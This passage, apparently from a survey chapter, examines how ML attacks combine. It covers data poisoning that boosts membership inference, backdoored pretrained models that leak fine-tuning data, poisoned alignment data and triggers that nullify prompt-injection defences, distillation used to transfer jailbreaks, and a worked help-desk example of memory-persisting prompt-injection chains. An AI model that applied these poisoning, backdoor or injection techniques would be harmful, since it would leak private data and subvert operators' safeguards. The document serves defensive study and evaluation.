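Poisoning can also make a model reveal other people's data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a game between an attacker and a challenger. The challenger draws a training set and either includes a target record or leaves it out. The attacker, who knows the record but not whether it is included, adds poisoned examples. The challenger then trains a model on the combined data and lets the attacker query it. The attacker wins by correctly guessing whether the record was in the training set.

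The attacker needs the original record's presence in the data to make as much difference to the model as possible. Planting exact copies of the record would make the two cases harder to tell apart, because the model would memorise it whether or not the original was there.

The simplest example is a classifier that labels an input by a majority vote of its five nearest training examples. Suppose the attacker plants four exact copies of the target, two with the correct label and two with the same wrong label, plus a slightly altered copy with the wrong label. If the target itself is in the training data, the five nearest examples are the target and its four exact copies, so the correct label wins three to two. If it isn't, the altered copy takes the fifth place and the wrong label wins. The attacker can therefore tell with certainty, from one query, whether the target was in the training data.

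Neural networks don't have such clean tie-breakers, but a similar attack works on them. The attacker plants several copies of the target with the same wrong label. The model learns the wrong label, and the correctly labelled original, if present, becomes an outlier with a strong influence toward the correct label. For one picture of a ship, the unpoisoned models' confidence in the correct label was 99.99–100% when the picture was in the training data and 99.98–100% when it wasn't. With 16 mislabelled copies, those ranges fell to 0.4–28.5% and 0–2.4%, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the picture was in the training data.

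On CIFAR-10, eight mislabelled copies, about 0.03% of a model's training set, raised the LiRA attack's true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Random guessing would identify 0.1% of members at that setting, with or without poisoning. The interaction effect is therefore 59 − 7 − 0.1 + 0.1, or about 52 percentage points.

Poisoning did the most harm to people whose data had been safest. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to identify without poisoning, four copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning also reduced the computation the attack needed. With enough poison, a single confidence threshold for all images worked nearly as well as LiRA with 128 imitation models.

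Tramèr and colleagues also hid six-digit secrets in the training text of small language models. The attacker could choose the text before a secret and plant 64 passages that repeated this text but followed it with wrong digits. Finding the secret then took a median of 230 guesses, compared with 9,018 without poisoning.

At low false-positive rates, giving each copy a different wrong label made the attack less effective than no poisoning. When the developer capped how much any single example could affect training, planting more than one copy also weakened the attack, although the ordinary attack without poison still worked well.

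### Altered models that leak their owners' data

*Truth Serum* assumes that the attacker can write to the dataset that holds the private records. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) calls this a strong assumption, since developers usually check the data they fine-tune on. In its attack, the attacker alters a pretrained model and publishes it. A company then fine-tunes the model on clean private records, which the attacker never touches, and the attacker queries the result.

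For language models, the attacker first trains the model to memorise the target records. Fine-tuning then strengthens the model's memory of the records in the company's data, while the model tends to forget the rest. In a test with personal details and a small model of 125 million parameters, poisoning raised the true-positive rate from 4.9% to 87.4%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The test favoured the attacker, because each record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. The effect also depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the others, poisoning raised the rate from 2.0% to 32.6%. With a version of LoRA that also stores the model at 4-bit precision, the rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.9%.

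Membership inference requires the attacker to already have a candidate record. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, removed that requirement. Before releasing a model, their malicious provider trains it to repeat user queries from its training data when given a special instruction. The model then also repeats queries that a company later adds by fine-tuning it. Over 99% of the queries in the companies' datasets were absent from the provider's data, yet the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of a set of 5,000 word for word. This rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew the queries' opening words.

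The attack depends on the company training the model to predict the customers' queries as well as the replies, as several popular fine-tuning tools do by default. The help-desk company could easily train its assistant to predict only the replies, since it has little reason to teach it to write queries.

A more general defence is differential privacy, a way of training that provably limits how much any one record can affect the model. The limit holds for any training set, including a poisoned one, so Tramèr and colleagues expect it to stop their attack. But the protection depends on how tight the company makes the limit. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, altered a pretrained model so that fine-tuning wrote individual examples directly into its weights. They could then tell with 100% accuracy whether a record had been used. Against differentially private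 training, their attack extracted almost as much as the mathematical limit allowed. Some developers had chosen loose limits, presumably because they expected real attacks to fall well short of them, but this is unsafe if the pretrained model has been altered. Tight limits can make the model less useful, and Zhang and colleagues found no defence, including differential privacy, that stopped their attack without a substantial loss of usefulness.

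### Poisoning followed by prompt injection

A model that resists injected instructions learned to do so in training, and poisoned training data can teach it to follow them instead. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, poisoned the examples that developers use to teach a model which answers people prefer. Each poisoned example joined two harmless requests in the form of a prompt injection and marked the answer to the second request as the better one. The examples had no fixed trigger. The model learned to follow a second instruction when it interrupts the first.

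They added 100 such examples to 1,000 clean ones and tested the model on 49 pairings of an original task with an injected task. Their stricter score, which runs from 0 to 1, counts an injection as successful only if the model does the injected task instead of the original one. For Llama-3-8B, this score rose from 0.39 to 0.66 with one clean dataset and from 0.37 to 0.70 with another. The three other open models also became more vulnerable, with scores rising by 0.06 to 0.32. Results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a company that checked only those would not notice the added vulnerability.

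Other kinds of poisoning did not have this effect. An ordinary jailbreak backdoor lowered the score by 0.01, and reversing people's preferences in some examples raised it by 0.01. The poison has to prepare the particular attack that follows, so a tester who pairs a standard backdoor with a standard injection could find no interaction and be wrongly reassured.

In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker plants training examples that teach the model to obey any instruction with a trigger on both sides. The developer then trains the model to ignore injected instructions, using one of two published defences. StruQ uses examples that contain an injection and labels the answer to the original request as correct. SecAlign also includes the answer to the injected instruction, as the one to avoid.

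One test used instructions to output a phishing link. The table gives the success rate of the best of five ordinary injection methods, and the rate when the attacker added the trigger:

| Model | StruQ, ordinary injection | StruQ, with trigger | SecAlign, ordinary injection | SecAlign, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 25.2% | 100% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.0% | 96.4% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
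| Llama3-8B | 39.4% | 100% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

The trigger almost entirely cancels SecAlign, which looks like a nearly complete solution when tested only with ordinary injections. This is probably because the defensive examples never contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts what the model learned about it. The trigger added much less when the injected instruction asked for a secret password from the system prompt. Mistral-7B with SecAlign revealed the password in 63% of cases with the trigger, compared with 56% for ordinary injections.

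Chen and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of 100,000 training examples (2%). With only 500 poisoned examples, the results on Qwen2-7B were about the same. With 100, the attack's success rate fell to about 70% on the undefended model, and StruQ reduced it to about 7%, so a defence can still work against a weak backdoor. Filtering the training data for odd-looking text did not help, because the poisoned examples repeated the original request and so looked more predictable than the clean ones.

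Without using a backdoor, Nasr and colleagues' automated searches broke most of the defences they tested, but such searches need many tries. An attacker with a backdoor does the hard work during training, and a single fixed message is then likely to succeed at the first attempt. A company that relies on limiting or monitoring repeated attempts would therefore have little chance of noticing the attack.

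### Fine-tuning followed by jailbreaks

Poisoned fine-tuning data can also remove a model's refusals. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary requests, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with a trigger and a compliant answer. The resulting models complied when the trigger was present but still refused without it, and they usually refused even when the prompt contained a similar-looking phrase. A tester with a standard list of harmful requests would find the refusals intact, and roughly guessing the trigger would not help much.

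The refusals survived partly by design, since the training data contained one refused harmful request for every poisoned one. An attacker who supplied only the poisoned examples might cause a more general loss of refusals, which testers would notice more easily. Refusals can also weaken by accident. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues titled *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*. A jailbreak test run before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about the model that customers will use, even if nobody has attacked it. The help-desk company would need to repeat the test every month.

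Failing to refuse harmful requests and obeying injected instructions seem to be partly separate faults. Shao and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor did not make injections more effective. When Chen and colleagues put a harmful instruction inside their trigger, the backdoored Qwen2-7B complied but the backdoored Llama3-8B refused. This test used one example per model, so it shows only that a model can have one fault without the other.

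### Could an attacker really get this access?

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that the researchers gave themselves write access to the training data. Few outsiders can add any examples to a company's private dataset, let alone enough to make up 2% or 10% of it, and none of these experiments shows that an outsider could do so unnoticed. The strength of this objection depends on where the data come from.

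Attackers' access to training data is least in doubt for text from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share of training data that 250 poisoned documents made up for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger doubt for web data is whether the backdoor survives filtering and post-training.

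Third-party fine-tuning sets give an attacker more control. Someone can publish a large and useful dataset that includes some poisoned examples, or submit such examples as a paid annotator. A dataset's publisher decides what share of it to poison, so they can match the 2% in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but developers still have to choose to use the dataset. The attacks through altered models likewise depend on someone choosing to use the altered model. Wen and colleagues suggest that developers publish checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, so that users can recognise a tampered copy of a well-known model. Checksums would not help if the original provider were the attacker.

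Anyone can submit user feedback, but it gives an attacker less control. Shao and colleagues describe how a malicious user could send a chatbot prompts that contain injections, then rate the answers that obey the injections as good. They did not test this on a live service, where the operator might discard suspicious ratings.

In both prompt-injection experiments, the attacker wrote both the requests and the answers in the poisoned examples, but a help-desk customer writes only the ticket. To create a poisoned example, the attacker has to get the assistant to follow an injected instruction once, and the company then has to train on that exchange. If injections work 2% of the time, 5,000 hostile tickets would produce 100 examples of the assistant obeying and 4,900 of it behaving correctly, and training on all of them would probably make it more resistant. The attack becomes plausible if the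 company keeps only exchanges that customers rated highly, because the attacker can then give high ratings only to the 100 in which the assistant obeyed.

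## How stolen models and inferred data prepare later attacks

Extraction needs far less access than poisoning, because any customer of the help-desk company can question the assistant and train a surrogate on its answers. The attacker can then test hostile messages on the surrogate in private. They can also use the surrogate's parameters and gradients, whereas the company keeps those of the real assistant hidden.

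This helps only if attacks found on the surrogate transfer, meaning they also succeed against the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of transfer between classifiers, assumes an attacker who sends the target no queries while preparing the attack. Extracting a copy does require queries, often a great many, but they can all be ordinary questions, so the first hostile message the company receives may already work on the copy.

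The idea of using stolen models to prepare later attacks is about ten years old. Wang and Luan credit a 2016 paper by Tramèr and others with showing that extracting a model can help an attacker recover its training data, and a 2017 paper by Papernot and others with using extracted models to make adversarial examples. In 2024, Carlini and others partially recovered commercial language models. An attacker can't run a single recovered layer as a chatbot, so the practical way to get a surrogate of a language model is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

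### Whether copying a language model helps a jailbreak transfer

Jailbreaks found on one language model often fail on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) investigated why some work on both, then tested whether an attacker can use distillation to make jailbreaks transfer.

They used 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts (33 strategies applied to 313 harmful requests) and collected ten answers to each. A judge model scored every answer from 0, for safe or irrelevant, to 1, for fully helpful with the harmful request. If *J*₁ to *J*₁₀ are the scores for one prompt on one model, then

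$$
\text{strength}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}J_i,\qquad \text{success}=\max_i J_i
$$

A prompt's strength is how reliably it works, and its success is whether it works at least once in ten tries. An attacker can calculate a prompt's strength on a surrogate but wants to predict its success on the target.

To compare two models, Angell and colleagues fed both of them 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal representation of every prompt. For each prompt they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If *G* and *G*′ are the sets of links between neighbouring prompts in the two models, their similarity is

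$$
m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}
$$

An attack's strength on one model was a better predictor of its success on another when the two models were more similar. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

Angell and colleagues then made models more similar on purpose. They collected a target's answers to 52,000 instructions and trained a model from a different family to reproduce them. All the instructions were harmless, since a cautious attacker might avoid sending harmful ones. To preserve the copy's refusals, they also trained it on 5,120 refusals it had produced before the distillation. Similarity rose most when they distilled Gemma-2 27B into Qwen-2.5 14B, from 0.28 to 0.42. That means the two models agreed on about 59 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, up from about 44.

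Jailbreaks that were strong on the copy succeeded more often on the target than those that were strong on the same model before distillation. This held for all three pairs of models tested, both for the fixed list of prompts, where the copy only helped to pick out the promising ones, and for new prompts made with a gradient-based search on the copy. This kind of search needs the model's parameters, so an outsider could not run it through a company's interface but could run it on the copy. Making the copy took 52,000 harmless questions.

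This is good evidence that the chain can work, but there is little of it. It comes from three pairs of models, the largest target had 27 billion parameters, and none was a closed commercial system with its own filters. Counting only the best of ten answers also favours the attacker. Angell and colleagues recommend putting safeguards in separate classifiers outside the model, because stronger safety training would not stop an attacker from copying the trained model.

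Copying can also produce a bad surrogate. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a Llama-3 8B model fine-tuned on the answers of Meditron, a medical model. Across 5,000 adversarial prompts, this copy failed more often than either of two reference models, and a random-search jailbreak succeeded against it in all 100 cases. Such a copy may itself be dangerous, but it is poorly suited to finding jailbreaks for the original, which might refuse many of the prompts that work on the copy. Angell and colleagues added refusals to their training data to prevent this.

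### When a public model is close enough

An attacker may not need to extract a model if a similar one is public. *NeuroStrike* (2025) used Google's downloadable Gemma-3 models as surrogates for the company's closed Gemini models, which share Gemma-3's architecture and training approach. Across all its black-box targets, the attack succeeded 63.7% of the time on average, far more often than plain harmful requests or hand-written jailbreaks. One target was the same model as its surrogate, which may have raised the average. The judge also labelled answers only as safe or unsafe, and Angell and colleagues warn that weak judges count non-refusals as successes even when they contain nothing harmful.

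Extraction looks even less necessary for attacks that use images. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) used three public CLIP models, which match pictures to text, to make adversarial images. These had an average success rate of 81.4% against frontier models that read images. With fewer CLIP models, the rate fell to as low as 60.0%. Each image took about four minutes to compute.

A test of how much extraction helps a later attack therefore needs a public model as its baseline. Suppose hostile emails written without any surrogate succeed against the help-desk assistant 2% of the time, emails chosen using a public model succeed 8% of the time, and emails chosen using an extracted copy succeed 14% of the time. Extraction adds only 6 percentage points, because the attacker could have gained the other 6 with the public model. Angell and colleagues made the right comparison when they tested the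 same surrogate before and after distillation.

They also found that distilling one Llama model into a smaller one hardly changed how similar the two were, probably because models in the same family already resemble each other. If the help-desk company built its assistant on an open-weight model, an attacker who identifies that model may already have a good surrogate. The company could then be exposed to transfer attacks even if it stopped all extraction.

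### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

AI developers reported extraction on a far larger scale in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. That month, OpenAI told a US House committee in a letter that Chinese companies were reaching its models through third-party routers. The letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, described a shift from collecting models' written-out reasoning to longer pipelines that generate, clean and rank training data.

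Anthropic could directly observe the number of exchanges, the repetitive prompts, and the payment methods and timing that accounts shared. It inferred which companies were behind the traffic from network addresses, request metadata and what other firms had observed. Anthropic expressed high confidence in that inference but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic also claimed that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted, which a count of exchanges can't establish. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the disclosure to argue for restrictions on chip exports.

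According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

US government agencies support the accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies, including all four above. But the advisory has at least one problem with dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

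Anthropic's February statement describes companies training rival products, but no case of anyone using a copy to find attacks on Claude. The campaigns are therefore evidence only about the first step, copying the model. They suggest that testers should assume a large query budget for that step. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, involved nearly three times as many exchanges as the number of answers Angell and colleagues needed for a useful surrogate. Limits on each account would have done little to slow it, since Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

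A company also can't rely on updates to make copies of its model obsolete. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. The help-desk assistant changes once a month, so an attacker who moved as quickly would have almost the whole month to use a fresh copy.

Some of the reported campaigns combined attacks. NSA, CISA and FBI allege that MiniMax used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was a MiniMax product. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the advisory also covers injections meant to expose a model's hidden reasoning. That reasoning is valuable data for training a copy of the model, so these injections prepare for extraction.

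### Backdoors that work against the thief

Developers can respond by making their models' answers less useful for copying. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several of the agencies' suggestions, such as varying how a model reaches a correct answer, or switching suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. An attacker who trains on the weaker model's answers gets a surrogate for that model instead of the intended target.

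Since a backdoor can weaken later extraction, as in the experiment that Wang and Luan cite, a model's owner can plant one as a defense, and an attacker can't choose to leave it out. The owner adjusts the model so that its answers carry a hidden pattern. The pattern does little harm to customers who read the answers, but someone who copies the model by training on thousands of those answers also trains the pattern into the copy. When the owner later presents the trigger, the copy malfunctions or responds in a way that reveals its origin.

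The defence depends on how the copier collects answers. If a backdoor affects only answers to prompts containing the trigger, a copy trained on answers to ordinary questions probably wouldn't learn it, because none of those answers would show the behaviour. The owner has to put some trace of the backdoor into ordinary answers too, which may reduce their quality.

The attack chain can also survive an inherited backdoor. A copy that misbehaves only when the trigger is present can match the original on all other inputs, so the attacker can still use it to search for jailbreaks. The backdoor might let the owner prove the theft afterwards, but proof is much less useful against an anonymous attacker who keeps the copy private than against a company selling it. The attacker can also search the copy for the trigger and, if they find it, may be able to set off the same behaviour in the owner's model.

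### Inferences that improve other inferences

An attacker can also prepare by learning about the target's training data. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines four attacks that an outsider can make on an image classifier after its release. Two of them, adversarial examples and membership inference, were described earlier. In the third, attribute inference, the attacker uses a model's internal representation of an image to predict something the model was not trained to report, such as the ethnicity of a person in a face-recognition model's input. In the fourth, property inference, the attacker estimates a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the ratio of men to women.

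Each combination has a primary attack, which pursues the attacker's goal, and a support attack, which makes it more effective. Liu and colleagues sort the combinations by when the support attack helps:

- At the preparation level, it improves the materials for the primary attack. Property inference estimates how common an attribute is in the target's training data, and the attacker uses the estimate to choose examples for training an attribute-inference classifier.
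- At the execution level, it supplies extra information while the primary attack runs. The attacker adds noise to an image until the model changes its label and measures how much noise that took. Images from the training data tend to withstand more noise, so the amount helps to identify them. It also varies with the make-up of the training data, which helps property inference.
- At the evaluation level, it corrects the primary attack's results. If property inference shows that most of the training images were of animals, the attacker raises the membership score of an animal picture.

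The team tested three model designs on three image collections, using CoAT, a toolkit they built for the purpose. CoAT keeps the attacks separate from the code that combines them, so that other researchers can replace an attack or add a combination. These are the accuracies for one of the designs, ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10:

| Level | Support attack | Primary attack | Primary attack alone | With support |
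|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Property inference | Attribute inference | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| Execution | Adversarial examples | Membership inference, using similar data | 0.664 | 0.851 |
| Execution | Adversarial examples | Property inference | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Evaluation | Property inference | Membership inference, using part of the real training data | 0.631 | 0.669 |

The largest gain is the least convincing because it starts from an accuracy of 0.500, which is what guessing would achieve, so the attribute attack alone had failed completely. On VGG19, another of the designs, the attack worked well alone, and adding property inference raised its accuracy only from 0.905 to 0.921. Even that baseline is unstable, because the unsupported attack on VGG19 scores 0.500 in a later experiment in the same paper. Liu and colleagues blame the failures on imbalanced training examples for the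 attack. But the target models in this experiment had learned from balanced data, so an attacker who routinely balanced their own examples might have done as well without property inference.

The gain in membership inference is more impressive, partly because it also appears under the stricter measure. For ResNet18 trained on Places, a dataset of scenes, an attacker with white-box access and part of the training data raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 49% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It is less clear that the two attacks strengthen each other, because Liu and colleagues compare their combination only with the ordinary membership attack, and earlier researchers had already inferred membership from the amount of noise alone. If noise alone gave an accuracy of, say, 0.80 on CIFAR-10, the interaction effect would be 0.851 − 0.664 − 0.80 + 0.50, or about −0.11, and most of the gain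 would come from the noise-based attack being better than the ordinary one.

Property inference improved modestly but consistently. Liu and colleagues tested it on 100 models, so the rise in accuracy from 0.890 to 0.960 means seven more correct answers, which could be partly luck. But accuracy rose in all nine pairings of model design and image collection. They estimate that the added information saved the attacker from training at least 300 more imitation models.

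Property inference helped membership inference very little, because a fact about the whole training set gives only a weak hint about any one image. Accuracy rose slightly, and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from zero to 0.2%. Longer chains also added little. Using adversarial examples to improve the property inference that supports attribute inference raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.901.

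Some combinations made the attack less accurate. When Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the tightest differential privacy setting, property inference alone had an accuracy of 0.890, but adding adversarial examples reduced it to 0.610. An attacker who noticed this would stop using the adversarial examples. Differential privacy held ordinary membership inference to 0.529 on CIFAR-10, but adversarial examples raised that to 0.659. The protected classifiers were hardly usable, with at most 46% accuracy on new images, compared with 68% for the unprotected model.

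None of these four attacks changes the target, so one can help another only through what the attacker learns. Liu and colleagues leave out training-time attacks, including the poisoning that makes membership inference more accurate, because they consider the assumption that an attacker can interfere with training too strong. They leave out extraction because they regard it as turning a black-box model into a white-box one, which falls outside their definition of a combination.

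But extraction gives the attacker white-box access only to a copy, which may differ from the original in ways that affect inference attacks. Attribute inference in this study needs the target's internal representations. A copy trained only on the target's answers might represent images differently, and it might contain no trace of individual training records. Similarly, a copy of the help-desk assistant could be good enough for choosing hostile emails but useless for finding out whose tickets the company trained on. To test this, researchers would need to run each inference attack on the original and on an extracted copy, using language models as well as image classifiers.

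## How prompt injection connects the parts of a system

Most of the chains described so far end with a message to the live system, such as an email with hidden instructions. The harm that message causes depends on what the model is connected to.

The model reads an attacker's text in the same stream as its operator's instructions, and it has permissions that the attacker may lack. The help-desk assistant, for example, reads emails from strangers and can look up accounts and send mail. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because outsiders can trick it into using its authority for them. Other systems then use the model's output. A summary goes into the document store, a lookup request goes to the account software, and a reply may reach another company's AI assistant. Each of these systems may trust the text because it came from the company's own model.

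Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that both cause a system to treat data as commands, but prompt injection can affect more of the system. SQL injection usually damages only a database. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a prompt injection can reach everything the application has permission to use, so its effects range from a false answer to running the attacker's code.

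### One email's path through the help-desk assistant

Suppose the assistant writes a short summary of each case and saves it in the document store to help with later cases. An attacker sends an email that contains an ordinary question and an instruction.

| Step | What happens | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reads the email and follows the instruction | From outside data to instructions |
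| 2 | It saves a case summary containing a false company procedure | From one conversation to permanent storage |
| 3 | A week later, a logged-in customer asks a related question, and the assistant retrieves the summary | From the attacker's session to a customer's |
| 4 | Following the false procedure, the assistant looks up the customer's account | From text to a tool that uses the customer's permissions |
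| 5 | It emails a copy of the record to the attacker | From the company's systems to the outside |

The account software works correctly at step 4, since it returns a record only when the record's owner has logged in, and she has. At step 3, the attacker's text also becomes more credible, because the assistant now finds it among the company's own documents. If the company later fine-tunes the model on this exchange, the false procedure may enter the model's weights, and deleting the summary will not remove it.

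A tester who sends hostile emails and checks the replies would find nothing wrong, because the attacker's own conversation ends without a leak. To find the leak, the tester would have to keep the altered store and open a second session as another customer.

### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a list of the steps in an intrusion, which defenders use to find places to stop it. The defence company Lockheed Martin published a well-known version in 2011. Brodt and colleagues adapted the idea to attacks that begin with a prompt, which they call promptware. They analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and their case-by-case table gives these totals:

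| Step | What the attacker gains | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Instructions enter the text that the model is reading | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or its operator forbids | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt finds out which tools and data are available | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker can send the compromised system new instructions | 2 |
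| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money, runs code or does other harm | 36 |

In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker does the reconnaissance before breaking in. In prompt injection, it happens afterward, when the injected prompt gets the model to examine its own surroundings. This reconnaissance is rare because most attackers in the sample already knew which product they were targeting and could plan the later steps in advance. Command and control requires persistence, so that the attacker has a lasting foothold to send new instructions to, and an application that fetches text from the internet.

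In March 2024, researchers demonstrated a five-step attack, the Morris II worm. A hostile email reached an AI email assistant, overrode its restrictions and stayed in the store of past emails that the assistant searched. When the assistant later retrieved the email, the hostile text made the assistant leak data and copy the text into outgoing messages, which spread it to other people's assistants. In another five-step demonstration, a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to control household devices and stream video of the victim.

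None of the 36 cases goes beyond five steps. Brodt and colleagues present the seven steps as an aid to thinking. They don't claim that the steps cover every attack or have sharp boundaries, since attackers can skip steps, merge them or carry out several at once. Some of the labels are broad. For GeminiJack, an attack on Google's enterprise assistant, they list the assistant's retrieval of the hostile document without any user action as privilege escalation, though this isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense.

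The evidence that chains are getting longer is weaker than the paper suggests. No case from 2023 reaches four steps, compared with 7 of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from January 2025 to January 2026. But there are only three cases from 2023, and the difference between the later periods (58% and 71%) could easily be chance. The paper also gives three different totals for cases with four or more steps: 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction and 22 in a summary table. The individual entries add up to 22.

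The sample consists of prominent cases, mostly demonstrations by researchers, so it shows what attackers could do to real products but gives little evidence of how often they do it. Freysa, an AI agent that guarded a cryptocurrency wallet as a public challenge, did lose money. In November 2024, a participant persuaded it to hand over about $47,000 with an attack that took only three steps and succeeded on the 482nd attempt.

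### How injected text persists

Brodt and colleagues separate two kinds of persistence. In nine of the 17 persistent cases, the hostile text is stored in documents, emails or calendar entries and reaches the model only when the application retrieves it. In six, the text enters a memory that the application loads into every conversation, such as ChatGPT's saved memories. The remaining two cases used a code repository and a single continuing session. Brodt and colleagues describe reactivation from a saved memory as guaranteed, but the application guarantees only that the text will be in the model's input again. The model may still not act on it.

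*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning through memory, describes memory with two operations. Let *M*ₜ be the memory after session *t*, and *τ*ₜ the record of that session, including the user's request *x*ₜ, the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and its final answer. Let *c*ₜ be what the agent retrieves before it starts work. Then

$$
M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t),\qquad c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)
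$$

*U* is the software's method for updating the memory, such as extracting facts or merging notes, and *ρ* is its method for searching the memory. The attacker alters one tool result in one session, but not the users' requests, the memory software or any later tool result. Because the altered result is part of *τ*, *U* can write it into memory and *ρ* can return it in later sessions.

The poison has to get through several stages before it does harm. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates writing, retrieval and use, which gives

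$$
\Pr[\text{success}]=\Pr[\text{written}]\times\Pr[\text{retrieved}\mid\text{written}]\times\Pr[\text{used}\mid\text{retrieved}]
$$

The memory software may shorten or reword the text, but the attack can still work if the meaning stays the same. Measuring each stage shows a defender where an attack failed. If the help-desk assistant saved a hostile summary but never retrieved it during the test, the company has not shown that the assistant would ignore the summary after retrieving it.

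An attacker may not need special access to get past the first stage. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can plant memories just by asking questions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under idealised conditions, this attack has a success rate of over 95% for planting a memory and 70% for changing the agent's behaviour.

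Sunil and colleagues found that the attack worked far less often when the agent already had legitimate memories, probably because an agent retrieves only a few memories at a time, so genuine ones can crowd out the planted one. A help-desk store with thousands of real documents should therefore be harder to poison than an empty test system, except on subjects that few of those documents cover.

A third party can also plant memories in an agent through material it reads while working for someone else. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that content on one website can affect what a web-browsing agent later does on another. *Zombie Agents* describes a similar attack, in which the agent saves hostile web content during a harmless task and later treats it as an instruction. In both attacks, the harm may come long after the user visited the attacker's page.

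### Why checking one step at a time misses delayed attacks

*MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) found that screening text before the assistant saves it lets through records that look harmless alone but become harmful when the agent retrieves them together, or when a trigger appears. In the help-desk store, one note might list an outside address as belonging to the company's auditor, and another might say that auditors receive copies of account records. Neither note would stand out, since a company could have good reasons to store either one. A filter that checks each record separately can miss the harm they cause together, just as testing each attack separately can miss the harm of combined attacks.

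A study of 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks found the same weakness in checks on single steps. One of the researchers describes the study in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. It covered four types of attack on agents with memory: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The researchers followed the agents' behaviour over time rather than recording only whether each attack succeeded. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass checks on individual steps, and their effects appeared only in later interactions.

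Slow drift is difficult to catch because no single change is large. An attacker who wants the help-desk assistant to approve $500 refunds might raise its remembered limit from $50 in 90 steps of $5. Comparing each new limit with the previous one would show only a $5 increase, while comparing it with the original limit would quickly reveal the drift.

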